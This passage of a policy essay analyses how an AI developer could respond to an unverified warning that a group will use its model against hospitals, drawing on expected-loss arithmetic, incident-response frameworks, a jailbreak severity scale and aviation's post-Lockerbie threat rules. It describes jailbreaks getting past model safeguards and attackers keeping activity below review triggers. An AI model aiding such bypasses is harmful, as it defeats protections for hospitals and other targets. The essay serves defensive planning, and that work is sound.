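People who would restrict first can accept this arithmetic and still reject waiting. They would point out that 0.9% is low only if the company needs to be confident that the tip is true. By the expected-loss threshold in the previous section, a 0.0004% chance is enough to justify a $20,000 suspension that would avert, on average, half the harm of a $10 billion attack. A tip that has passed triage is more than 2,000 times as likely as that to be real. Suspending 112 groups to reach one real attacker would cost about $2.2 million and avert $5 billion of harm on average. The company could easily afford to refund and compensate the 111 innocent groups.

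This is a strong reply, and when so much is at stake it holds even if the informant is being deliberately manipulative. If the informant has picked a suspicious-looking victim and the chance is only 1 in 5,600, a suspension is still worth up to about $900,000. But the reply depends on the size of the threatened harm. If the tip were about a fraud that would cost its victims $1 million, a 0.9% chance of averting half of that loss would be worth only about $4,500, and the company should check the tip before it spends $20,000 on a suspension. If the fraud would cost $100 million, a suspension would be worth up to about $450,000. A weekend's suspension would normally cost far less than that, but it could cost a small firm more if it fell on the day of a product launch.

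The reply does not work for wide restrictions either. The threshold for a model-wide cut-off costing $50 million was 1%, so a tip with a 0.9% chance of being real falls just short, and one more independent check would either put it far above the threshold or rule it out. The reply also does not justify giving the police a user's name when the only evidence is an anonymous email, because an innocent person might be hurt and a refund would not undo that. The company can still warn the hospitals that an attack may be coming, without naming anyone.

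## The case for graded measures agreed in advance

A tip with a 0.9% chance of being true easily justifies suspending a few accounts, but does not quite justify cutting off every user. People who favour a graded response point out that a developer has many measures between these two. They want the developer to decide beforehand which measure goes with which strength of evidence, and when each measure ends. The person on duty on Friday evening could then look up which measures are allowed for an email of this kind, instead of arguing about it with whoever is available.

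For AI developers, the idea goes back to 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues found very little public work on what a company should do if a model proved dangerous after release. They took their list of restrictions largely from earlier research on testing models for extreme risks, and their procedure from a guide to computer security incidents by NIST, the US standards institute.

### Five types of restriction

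| Type | Examples | Use against the group in the Friday email |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocking named people or groups, or admitting only approved ones | Suspend accounts that match the group's name |
| By frequency of use | Capping the prompts a user may send in an hour, or the number of users or applications | Slow down an automated attack |
| By capability or feature | Filtering outputs, limiting how much text the model can take in, limiting how far it can act alone | Block help with breaking into networks |
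| By use case | Banning high-stakes applications, offering narrower versions, cutting the model off from the web and other tools | Stop the model from operating other software |
| Shutdown | Withdrawing the model, powering it off, destroying it | Deny the model to everyone |

Restricting specific users is the least disruptive option, provided that the company knows whom to restrict. If the group's name matches no account, the company still knows what kind of misuse to expect, so it can restrict the relevant capability instead. A cap on use hinders an automated attack, which may need thousands of requests, much more than it hinders a person typing questions. However, an attacker with many accounts can stay below the cap on each. Restricting specific use cases works only if the company knows what its customers are doing with the model.

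Besides blocking particular users, a company can draw up a list of approved users in advance, so that it can cut off everyone else and leave, say, the emergency services connected. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, people use a model to run a campaign against a small country's government and to steal trade secrets. The developer cannot identify them, so it limits prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy. It lifts the limit several months later, after finding the culprits.

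In their other scenario, attackers get past a model's safeguards faster than the developer can repair them, and the model gives out instructions for making an airborne form of rabies. The developer considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides the attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model for everyone until it has tested a repair.

An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) later applied the same restrictions to a case similar to the one in the Friday email, in which a hostile group uses a model to attack essential services. The developer blocks the group if it can identify it. Otherwise, it may admit only vetted users, cap their use and disable the riskiest cyber functions.

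### Setting triggers and release rules

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. In preparation, the developer works out how someone could do serious harm with its model and sets a trigger for each threat. In their example, the model could make biological weapons easier to design, and the trigger is evidence that someone is using it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by the same methods. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous version until it has fixed the problem.

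During monitoring, staff look for the triggers in the company's own logs, users' reports and the news, and repeat their safety tests on models already in use. When an alert proves false, they adjust the rule that produced it. During execution, they tell the authorities, judge how serious the incident is, apply the restriction and switch customers to their fallback systems. During recovery, the developer repairs the model, restores service, reviews what went wrong and revises the triggers accordingly.

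Release rules are easy to neglect because people rarely think about how an emergency will end while they are in it. Drug trials have had to solve this problem. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused Covid-19 trials when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the drug or vaccine was responsible. O'Brien and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which an independent safety board investigates and recommends restarting, staying stopped or restarting slowly, and regulators review its advice. They admit that this can be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

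Agreeing on measures in advance is supposed to hold a company to its plan when it would most like to make an exception, such as when a large customer is threatening to leave or a launch is days away. Whether it does depends partly on the wording. Most of the twelve developers covered by *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) use phrases like "may consider" for major steps, which leaves them free to do nothing.

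### Bombers that could turn back

The US Air Force faced a similar choice during the Cold War. Missiles launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to reach the United States, and missiles from a submarine near the coast much less, so commanders had only minutes to react to a warning that might be false. If they waited and the warning was real, their bombers might be destroyed on the runways. The air force therefore let its bombers take off on an ambiguous warning, fly towards the Soviet Union, and turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to attack. Nobody could recall a missile after launch, so an ambiguous warning could justify sending up the bombers but not firing missiles.

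On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because simulated attack data had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Within minutes, officers had checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack and found no sign of one.

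On 3 June 1980, displays showed incoming missiles, in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down when the sensors again showed no attack. The same thing happened three days later, and engineers eventually traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip.

The bombers did not take off on either occasion. The crews could take several steps before take-off, and each step gave officers time to look at evidence that did not come from the faulty computers. If the only choices had been to fire the missiles or do nothing, the officers would have had to guess whether the displays were right.

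The bombers were also set up to turn back if they heard nothing, so an aircraft went home if its radio failed or headquarters forgot about it. A suspended account, by contrast, usually stays closed if everyone forgets about it. To copy the bombers, a developer would have to make every restriction expire at a set time unless someone renews it.

Reversible steps still carry risks, which can grow if the steps continue indefinitely. Soviet commanders might have mistaken a mass take-off for the start of an attack. For years the air force also kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that they would survive an attack that came without warning. It stopped in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material.

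### A severity scale for jailbreaks

To choose a measure that fits the problem, a developer needs a way to rate how serious the problem is. The most developed attempt concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and it grew out of a dispute over a warning. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and a related model, Claude Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

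The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. As the think tank CNAS recounts in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), officials said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported it, while Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said it had seen only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The two sides had no agreed measure of severity, and their dispute over this one report ended with the withdrawal of a widely used model.

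Anthropic then started work on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early draft in July. The scale rates a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available (capability gain), how many kinds of attack it works for (breadth), how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack (ease of weaponisation), and how easily an attacker could obtain it (discoverability). The scores add up to one of five levels (none, low, medium, high or critical), each meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

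Capability gain carries the most weight. If it is zero, the jailbreak goes to the bottom level whatever its other scores. The draft's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that enabled a model to find the flaw then, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

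Staff may raise the level set by the total if, for example, no fix is likely soon or the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, but they may not lower it.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how to respond, but it has specified a response only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one being used to devastate power grids or banking systems. It would begin deploying preliminary mitigations for these as soon as it had confirmed the severity. The July draft explains how to grade a jailbreak but doesn't assign a response to each grade.

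CNAS comes closer to specifying the responses. It recommends that the US government match its response to the assessed risk, from patching the jailbreak, to fixing the safeguards more broadly, to admitting only users with a verified identity, to cutting off public access. A developer could pair these four responses with the levels from low to critical, although neither organisation has proposed this. CNAS adds that the government can help protect the systems attackers are likely to target. For a hospital, that protection might do more good than restricting any one model.

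The industry has not settled on Anthropic's draft scale. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, a body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a similar scale that scores each of four criteria from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

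### The hospital tip, step by step

Suppose the company in the Friday example has adopted a graded plan, and a quick search finds two accounts matching the group's name. The analyst on duty copies the accounts' records, in case the users try to delete them, then suspends both accounts. The plan lets the analyst do this alone because a suspension costs about $20,000 and the company can undo it on Monday.

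The next step is to tighten the filters on requests that involve breaking into networks, in case the group has other accounts. This need not stop anyone's work completely. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a stricter filter, it had an older model answer the blocked requests and notified users when this happened. But Anthropic admits that the stricter filter also catches more harmless coding and debugging requests.

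Security staff at hospitals would suffer most from such a filter. Anthropic classes penetration testing and writing exploits as useful to defenders but dangerous in the wrong hands, and blocks both for Fable 5 until it has better ways to tell who is asking. A company with a list of approved hospital teams could exempt them, but it would have to watch their accounts closely over the weekend, since those would be the most valuable for the group to steal.

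Suppose the filters cost $2 million in disrupted work over the weekend and would avert another $500 million of harm if the warning were true. They are worth using if the warning has more than a 0.4% chance of being true. The emailed warning has a 0.9% chance, so the company should use them. A company that considered only the cheapest and the most drastic measures would have missed this option.

The analyst then looks for a second source by asking other developers, the police and the hospitals' security bodies whether they have heard anything about the group and, if so, where their information came from. The suspension expires at noon on Saturday and the filters expire on Monday morning, unless a manager renews them and records a reason.

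### How much a second source adds

The strength of new evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it turns up when a warning is true than when it is false. Suppose the company asks its contacts about 1,120 tips that have passed triage, 10 real and 1,110 false. The contacts have independent information supporting half of the real tips and 5% of the false ones, so the likelihood ratio is 10. With 5 real tips and about 56 false ones supported, a supported tip's chance of being real has risen from 0.9% to about 8%.

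This is well above the 1% threshold at which a model-wide restriction becomes worthwhile if the company has no narrower measure. Each less disruptive step the company has already taken raises that threshold.

| What the company has already done | Extra cost of a model-wide cut-off | Extra harm averted if the tip is true | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because no narrower measure is available | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
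| Suspended the group's accounts | About $50 million | $1 billion | 5% |
| Suspended the accounts and tightened the filters | $48 million | $500 million | Nearly 10% |

At 8%, the company should shut everyone out if it has no lead on the group. It should also shut everyone out if it has only suspended the accounts, but that result is fragile, because the threshold in the second row would rise from 5% to 15% if the cut-off also did $100 million of harm to hospitals' own defences. If the company has suspended the accounts and tightened the filters, it should leave the model running, even though a second source has supported the warning.

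The arithmetic depends on the second source being independent. Suppose the people who send false tips also fake a second report in another 20% of cases, perhaps by writing to a rival developer under a different name. Then 25% of false tips would have support, the likelihood ratio would drop from 10 to 2, and a supported tip would have a less than 2% chance of being true. The analyst therefore has to ask the contacts where they heard it.

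If nobody has heard anything, the chance falls from 0.9% to about 0.5%. That is too low to justify a model-wide cut-off, but it does not show that the email was a hoax, because the contacts in this example miss half of the real plans. On these numbers alone, the suspension would still be worth $20,000. But the tip was about that weekend, so once Monday comes without an attack, the suspension should lapse unless the company has new evidence.

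### When to restrict at once

On the graded view, a company should suspend accounts immediately when a warning points to particular accounts, the threatened harm is serious, the deadline leaves no time to check, and the company can reverse the suspension within days. The Friday email meets these conditions if the group's name matches an account. A similar email about a small fraud would not, because the harm isn't serious enough. An email about hospitals would also fall short if it didn't name the group, although it might still justify tighter filters.

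A model-wide cut-off needs stronger justification than narrower measures do. An independent source has to support the warning, or the company has to see the attack in its own logs. The attack also has to be one that narrower measures cannot stop, as in the rabies scenario, where the developer could not repair its filters fast enough.

Evidence of an attack in progress overrides the usual order. If staff see an account breaking into a hospital's network, they should close the account at once and investigate afterward. They can also skip milder measures, since a plan that lists measures from mild to severe does not require them to be tried in order.

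Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them, which is why nuclear reactors can shut down automatically. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic restrictions where harm would follow within moments and be irreversible, such as when a model is about to explain how to design a new pathogen or when someone is copying its weights. They would keep people in charge where the triggers are less clear, which includes almost every tip from outside.

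### Delay

A list of mild measures can make it easier for a nervous manager to stop too soon. The company can feel that it has responded after suspending two accounts and tightening a filter, while the group carries on under a third account. Anthropic's commitment for the most severe class of jailbreak also includes a delay, because the company acts once it has confirmed the severity. Confirmation may take only minutes if a power grid is already failing, but it could take until Monday for a weekend plot.

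In the earlier invented example, waiting six hours to cut off all users reduced the harm averted by $1 billion, or about $170 million an hour. If the warning is 8% likely to be true, each hour of delay costs about $14 million on average. If a company had no narrower measure and took four hours to agree on a cut-off, the delay would therefore cost more than the cut-off itself.

Each decision should have a time limit so that indecision doesn't block a response. If a second source supports the tip and nobody has decided within an hour, the next measure could take effect automatically. This rule produces more false alarms, and a manager could trigger a shutdown by missing a call, so it suits filters better than full shutdowns.

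### Gaming the categories

Anyone who knows the triggers can write a warning that meets them. If a plan calls for suspension whenever an email names a group, a target and a date, hoaxers will supply all three. Attackers who know the triggers can keep each account's activity just below the level that prompts a review. A developer could publish the kinds of measure it uses and keep the exact triggers secret, but then outsiders could not check whether it follows its own rules.

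The company also has reasons to rate a jailbreak too low, because a higher rating may force it to take expensive action. Anthropic lets staff raise a jailbreak's level but not lower it. However, this protects against underrating only after they have scored the four criteria, and those scores also depend on judgement. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a commentary on the draft by a security practitioner, argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and favours handing it to an independent industry body.

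Measuring capability gain against what is already available is sensible, as the Log4Shell example shows, because blocking what every scanner can do protects nobody. But if several developers' models have the same weakness, each company can point to the others and score its own jailbreak near zero. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes the same criticism of developers that measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that standards could weaken across the industry as a result. The same problem makes the Fable 5 case hard to judge. Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do, which is a good argument against withdrawing one model but a weaker one for leaving the flaw in all of them.

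### Scales that rate a technique and not a plan

A jailbreak scale measures how dangerous a technique would be if someone chose to use it. The Friday email is about what particular people intend to do, and they may not need a jailbreak. They could ask the model ordinary questions about hospital software, pose as security testers or use a stolen account with broader permissions. A plan that restricted access only in response to severe jailbreaks would not help the analyst who received the email.

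Software security has already had this trouble with CVSS, the standard scale that rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber explains that CVSS describes how bad a flaw could be in theory and leaves out whether anyone is exploiting it, and cites research that found that choosing flaws to fix by score alone was no better than choosing at random. A rival system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the effort, though it too leaves out how much the affected system matters to its owner. CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and adopted a method that takes more account of circumstances.

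According to Kumari, in *Explained*, Microsoft recommends rating jailbreaks by their consequences instead. This takes the circumstances into account but may come too late. The US government's scale for cyber incidents grades them by the damage they have done. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, points out that officials therefore cannot use the scale to set priorities for preventing future attacks.

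A developer therefore needs to judge the warning and the model separately. The source, the details and any corroboration determine how likely the plan is to be real, while the jailbreak scale helps estimate the share of the harm that a restriction would avert. If weaker models can do everything the group needs, the developer will avert little harm by withdrawing its model, even if the warning is certainly true. Suspending the two accounts would still be worth $20,000, and the company should put the rest of its effort into warning the hospitals.

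## What aviation learned about acting on warnings

Airlines faced warnings they could not check long before AI developers did, and US law now prescribes some of the airlines' responses. The rules date mainly from the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, about two weeks after an anonymous caller warned of a bomb on a Pan Am flight. Mistakes have continued under those rules. Air France cancelled flights at Christmas 2003 because of a plot that did not exist, and on Christmas Day 2009 a man whose father had warned a US embassy about him boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb.

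### The Helsinki warning

On 5 December 1988, a man telephoned the US embassy in Helsinki and said that within two weeks a Finnish woman would carry a bomb onto a Pan Am flight from Frankfurt to the United States. He named two people with ties to the Abu Nidal terrorist group as the organisers. The President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism (1990), which President George H. W. Bush set up after the victims' families pressed for an inquiry, later traced what became of the warning.

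On 7 December, a US security officer in Frankfurt told Pan Am about the call. That evening the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airline security, sent out a bulletin before anyone had finished assessing whether the call was credible. FAA officials explained that the Finnish authorities took such calls seriously, that an attack by Abu Nidal's group was plausible at the time, and that airlines were better off with an accurate bulletin than with rumours. The commission conservatively estimated that thousands of US government employees saw the warning, some as far away as Singapore and Rio de Janeiro. In Frankfurt, Pan Am began special screening of Finnish women who were changing to its US flights, and of anyone travelling with them.

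By 10 December, the Finnish police had decided that the call was not credible. The story closely resembled those in earlier calls to the Israeli embassy in Helsinki. Senior US officials accepted the police's conclusion but did not pass it on to the FAA, because they still saw other signs of terrorist activity in Western Europe and feared that airlines would relax if they heard. Pan Am learned of the conclusion anyway, from a US official in Helsinki by 12 December and from the British government three days later.

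The US embassy in Moscow did not learn until April 1989 that the call was a hoax. Some of its staff had read the bulletin and felt they had no right to use it in planning their own flights while other Americans knew nothing. They told the FAA that they intended to post a notice, got no reply, and posted it on 14 December, making the warning available to most of the roughly 2,000 Americans in the city.

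On 21 December, a bomb destroyed Flight 103, which had started in Frankfurt, and killed all 259 people on board and 11 in Lockerbie. News of the Moscow notice then made it seem that officials had saved themselves and left ordinary passengers to die. The Los Angeles Times (1988) wrote that a dozen embassy employees had reportedly changed their travel plans. The commission interviewed staff and checked travel records, and found only one person who had done so, a contractor booked to fly on 16 December. The number of cancellations for Flight 103 was normal, and 31 US government personnel died on it.

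Investigators from Finland, England, Scotland and the United States all concluded that the call had nothing to do with the bombing. The Finnish authorities, with American help, had investigated the suspected caller and the person he named, and the commission found nothing to contradict their conclusion. The two-week period the caller gave had also ended on 19 December, before the bombing. The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks, because US airlines and airports received 600 to 700 anonymous threats a year, and a hoaxer who wanted to sound convincing would name the kind of target that terrorists also preferred.

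### A true warning that changed nothing

Pan Am had also received a true warning. In October 1988, West German police raided a Palestinian group and later found a bomb in a member's car, hidden in a radio cassette player. On 18 November the FAA told airlines that an ordinary X-ray would probably miss such a bomb, and urged them to strictly apply the rule that every checked bag must belong to a passenger on the plane.

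Pan Am had abandoned that rule for bags arriving from other airlines. Since the spring it had only X-rayed them, and its headquarters had told security staff that if such a bag was on board and its owner failed to turn up, "we go!!!!!" Martin Huebner, the airline's security chief for West Germany, found the warning on his desk when he came back from holiday on 28 November. He gave it to the head of the company that did the screening, but nothing changed. The FAA could not compel airlines to act on a bulletin and had no way of knowing whether they had received it. The bomb on Flight 103 was in a radio cassette player in a suitcase, and Pan Am's records suggest that the plane may have carried one transferred bag that belonged to nobody on board.

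Pan Am could aim a measure at the false warning because it was specific, but it treated the true one, which named no airline, flight or date, as background information. Huebner came close to connecting the two when the Helsinki call made him ask whether X-raying checked bags was enough. He suggested that bags from Finland should no longer transfer automatically. If Pan Am had responded to the hoax by matching every transferred bag to a passenger, it might have stopped the real bomb, although the commission could not be certain. A developer that receives a doubtful tip about hospitals could likewise use it as a reason to repair a weak filter, which would also hinder attackers whom nobody has reported.

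### What 6,322 false threats prove

The FAA counted 6,322 bomb threats against US aircraft between 1980 and 1989, and none of them was true. The commission concluded that officials should presume an anonymous threat is false unless something suggests otherwise. It added that nobody can know how many attacks were prevented by the extra security that followed those threats.

Even if none of the 6,322 threats was real, real threats may still have been common enough to justify searches. If 1 threat in 2,100 were real, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing that many false ones in a row. The true rate was therefore probably below 1 in 2,100, but the count is not enough to tell how far below. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomb would do $2.7 billion of harm, that searching an aircraft costs $50,000, and that a search finds half of all bombs. The threshold formula C/(eL) then makes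 a search worthwhile if the threat has more than a 1 in 27,000 chance of being true. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 27,000, airlines would have needed about 81,000 false threats in a row, or nearly 130 years' worth.

On these figures, searching a plane after every threat would cost the airline industry about $32 million a year, and the industry would recover the money if one threat every 43 years was real. But the commission feared that publicising every threat would produce more of them, and hoaxers would have even more reason to call if they could empty a plane by doing so. It also noted that terrorists do not normally phone in a warning. US rules therefore require airlines to report every threat but to search only after some.

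### The rules after Lockerbie

The commission made 64 recommendations. Senator Lautenberg, who had served on it, complained in *Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism* (1990) that the FAA's security work was buried deep inside the agency and still aimed mainly at hijackers, although terrorists already preferred bombs. The US Congress responded that November with the *Aviation Security Improvement Act* (1990).

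By then the FAA had replaced its bulletins with two kinds of message, so that airlines could tell orders from background information. A security directive sets out measures an airline must take, and an information circular only informs. Airlines had to be able to receive a directive at any hour, acknowledge it in writing within 24 hours, and document within 72 hours what they had done. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has taken over this work, now sets the deadline in each directive. An airline that cannot carry out a measure must propose an alternative, and an airline that objects to a measure must comply in the meantime.

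The 1990 act also produced section 44905 of title 49 of the US Code, *Information about threats to civil aviation*. That section and the TSA's regulations set a different threshold for each action.

| Action | When US rules call for it |
|---|---|
| The airline tells the TSA | After any bomb threat |
| The airline warns the crew and the airport, and searches the aircraft | When the threat is specific and credible |
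| The airline takes set security measures | When the TSA issues a directive |
| The TSA cancels the flight | When nobody can adequately counter the threat |
| Officials warn the public | Case by case, considering credibility, specificity, the ability to counter the threat and what passengers could do about it |

The test for cancelling a flight is whether security staff can deal with the threat, and the law sets no minimum probability. If police know a suspected hijacker's name and flight, they can arrest him at the gate, so the flight may not need to be cancelled even when the hijacking is very likely.

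The commission illustrated the choice with an invented case. Analysts believe that within a month a terrorist group will attack one of "Widget Air's" flights from Madrid to New York, using plastic explosive hidden in an unknown everyday object. The airline has about 50 flights on the route that month, and a search would probably miss the bomb. The commission favoured telling the public and called cancelling all the flights completely unreasonable. That is debatable. If each cancellation cost $500,000 and an attack would do $2.7 billion of harm, cancelling all 50 flights would cost $25 million and be worthwhile if the chance of an attack were above about 1%. The analysts thought their information had a "reasonable probability" of being right, which sounds like more than 1%. The commission's answer is easier to defend if the group would wait a month or pick another airline, or if a public warning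 would keep most passengers away anyway.

In December 1989, Northwest Airlines received an anonymous threat against a flight from Paris to Detroit, and the Swedish press reported it. Northwest greatly increased security and let passengers change flights without penalty. The plane flew safely with a small fraction of the roughly 130 people who had booked.

The law also forbids warning only some potential travellers unless the threat applies only to them. In American Diplomacy's *Pan Am 103 and the Birth of No Double Standard* (2023), a former press officer at the Moscow embassy credits the embassy's notice with prompting this policy. By the same test, a developer could properly warn only hospitals about a threat that applied only to hospitals.

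### What an airline must do, and what it must decide

*Aircraft Operator Security* (2002), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out what an airline must do after a threat. Suppose someone emails an airline to say there is a bomb on its six o'clock flight to Chicago. The airline must notify the TSA, even if the email looks silly. It must also decide whether the threat is specific and credible. The email is specific because it names a flight, but its credibility is harder to judge if the airline knows nothing about the sender.

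If the airline judges the threat credible as well, it must immediately tell its security coordinators on the ground and on the aircraft about the threat, its assessment and the measures to be taken. The coordinator on the aircraft must pass this to the whole crew. The airline must also notify the airport at once. A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations then requires the airport to evaluate the threat itself and follow its own emergency plan.

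If the plane is at the gate, the airline must immediately take everyone off and search it. If it is in the air, the airline must give the pilot all the relevant information and inspect the plane as soon as it lands. If the plane is in foreign airspace, the airline must also notify the authorities of that country and of the country where it will land, which it can do by telling air traffic control. If the threat concerns a terminal or other building, the airline must warn the airport and the other airlines there and inspect the site.

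The rule on threats does not define "specific and credible", specify who makes the judgement, or give that person a deadline. It does not require the airline to tell passengers why they are getting off, and it does not specify when a plane with no bomb may leave. In the air, the pilot has to decide whether to divert, as the Ryanair pilots did over Belarus. Each airline's bomb-threat procedures, which need TSA approval, may settle some of these questions, but only people with a need to know may read them.

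An airline could avoid emptying a full plane by rating the threat as not credible. The duty to report every threat makes that harder, because the TSA also hears about threats the airline dismissed and can order measures itself. AI developers could accept a similar check by reporting all tips about planned attacks, with users' names removed, to a body that is free to disagree with their ratings. The body might also notice the same hoaxer writing to several companies, as the Finnish police recognised a story they had heard before.

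### Christmas 2003

A rule that depends on a warning's credibility fails if people misjudge the source. In December 2003, US intelligence officials told France that al-Qaida members would try to board flights from Paris to Los Angeles. The French prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, cancelled flights after an emergency meeting of ministers, according to The Independent's *Terror alarm stops flights but turns out to be false*. Air France cancelled six in all. The Associated Press's *France* (2003) reported that French investigators had questioned seven men whom US intelligence had identified and had found no evidence of a plot.

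On Christmas Day, US officials were still describing the intelligence behind the warning as current and credible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Terror Threat Hangs Over Flight Paths*. Tom Ridge, the secretary of homeland security, cited "a stream of intelligence" about attacks at least as large as those of September 2001, the newspaper Business Recorder reported.

The bad information had come from Dennis Montgomery, a government contractor who claimed he could decode al-Qaida messages hidden in Al Jazeera's broadcasts. The journalist James Risen says in PBS's *Reno casino conman pulled greatest hoax American history* that the White House trusted Montgomery's material so much that it considered ordering a passenger plane shot down over the Atlantic. After the cancellations, the French demanded access to his software, and their engineers concluded that his claims were an elaborate hoax.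 Younge reports in *CIA blunder on al-Jazeera 'terror messages'* that the analysis of the broadcasts also led British Airways, Continental and AeroMexico to cancel flights.

Statewatch's *Flights from France cancelled due to "mistaken identity" by US security agencies* reports another explanation, which French officials gave at the time. They said that the FBI had wrongly matched names on passenger lists. One suspect was a five-year-old whose name resembled that of a wanted Tunisian, and another was a Welsh insurance seller. Both explanations could be right, because officials who already believed that al-Qaida had chosen these flights could easily have taken a similar name on the passenger list as confirmation.

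Given what the French ministers knew, cancelling was reasonable. If six cancellations cost $3 million and would have prevented $30 billion of harm, a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack was enough to justify them. An attack must have seemed far likelier than that when the US government called the warning credible. The serious mistake was to rely on Montgomery's method before anyone independent had tested it. Airlines and foreign governments could hardly test it, because they received the conclusion and knew little about the source. The arrangement continued in February 2004, when British Airways and Air France cancelled five more flights. US officials said they had passed on the intelligence and left airlines and governments to choose between cancelling and adding security, according to DW's *Terror Alert Hits Transatlantic Flights* (2004).

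An AI developer is in the airline's position when a government tells it that a credible source expects an attack. The government need not identify the source, but the developer can ask what kind of source it is, whether its earlier warnings came true, and whether several reports all came from it. If officials cannot answer, the developer should treat the claim that the source is credible as unverified too.

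### The father's warning

On 25 December 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) describes a non-metallic device containing the explosive PETN. The committee's leaders said that the attack failed only because the device did not go off, and that officials had disregarded a parent's warning.

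Abdulmutallab's father had gone to a US embassy with his concerns, but the government had not put the son on its terrorist watchlist. Dennis Blair, then director of national intelligence, testified that the information "did not meet the existing policy standards", according to ASIS International's *9/11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010). It fell even further short of the standards for extra screening or a flight ban. Blair also admitted that intelligence agencies had failed to connect other information that would have got him listed. The White House (2010) blamed human errors and systematic breakdowns. Senators found, among other failures, that the office in charge of watchlisting had not looked for more evidence against him, according to Fox News' *A look at the points of error that resulted in attempted bombing*. Because officials had a named suspect, they had reason to keep searching rather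 than stop at a weak file.

*Terrorist Watchlist* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the attack had exposed weaknesses in how agencies nominated people for the list. It argued that agencies should routinely assess the effects of the changes they had made since.

One way to lower the standard is to require credibility but not corroboration, which would suit a case like this one. A father who reports his own son has little reason to lie, and officials know whom to question. By contrast, the Helsinki caller was anonymous and risked almost nothing. But a lower standard would also put more innocent people on the list, so the consequences of being listed matter.

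Suppose that an extra airport search costs $100 and would find half of all bombs, and that a bomb would do $1 billion of harm. Even 100 searches of a listed person would be worth their cost if the chance that the person planned a bombing were more than 1 in 50,000. A credible warning from a parent easily raises the chance above that. Barring people from flying can make them lose a job or keep them from their families, so it needs better evidence. A developer could likewise watch an account more closely after one credible tip and require more evidence before closing it permanently.

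### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

An airline can search a plane and send it on its way within hours, but no search of an account can show what its user intends. Suppose a threat against a flight is 1% likely to be true and a search would find 90% of bombs. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the threat is true falls to about 0.1%. If only half of the people planning an attack leave signs of it in their conversations with a model, finding no signs in a suspect's conversations lowers a 1% chance only to about 0.5%. Finding signs is also weaker evidence than finding a bomb in the hold, which proves the threat, because questions about hospital networks may come from a security tester.

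A plane search does not always settle the matter either. The bomb on Flight 103 was plastic explosive, which airport X-rays could not reliably detect, and it weighed at most half as much as the smallest charge the FAA's new detection machines could reliably find. An airline in 1988 could have searched the bags with the best equipment available and wrongly declared the plane safe. The bag-matching rule mattered because it did not depend on recognising a bomb, just as a limit on how many systems a model may probe in an hour does not depend on recognising a criminal.

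The threat to a flight also ends when the flight does. A bomber who fails to get a bag onto one plane must start again, but a user who loses an account may open another within minutes. A suspension also singles out one user, unlike a search that inconveniences all passengers equally and accuses none of them. The closest equivalent to withdrawing a model from everyone is grounding a whole fleet, since cancelling one flight leaves the rest of the timetable intact.

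US officials were also wrong to keep the Finnish verdict from the FAA. A developer that has passed a tip to hospitals should tell them promptly when it no longer believes the tip. Otherwise, they will waste staff time on it and trust the next one less. If other dangers remain, the developer can say so separately.

Under the airline rules, the company that received the Friday email would only have to report it, because the email is specific but nothing yet makes it credible. The calculations in the earlier sections support going further and suspending a matching account at once, because a suspension does so little harm. This is compatible with the rules, which set the least that an airline must do after a threat and leave it free to search a plane on weaker evidence.

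## Whether false alarms wear down the response

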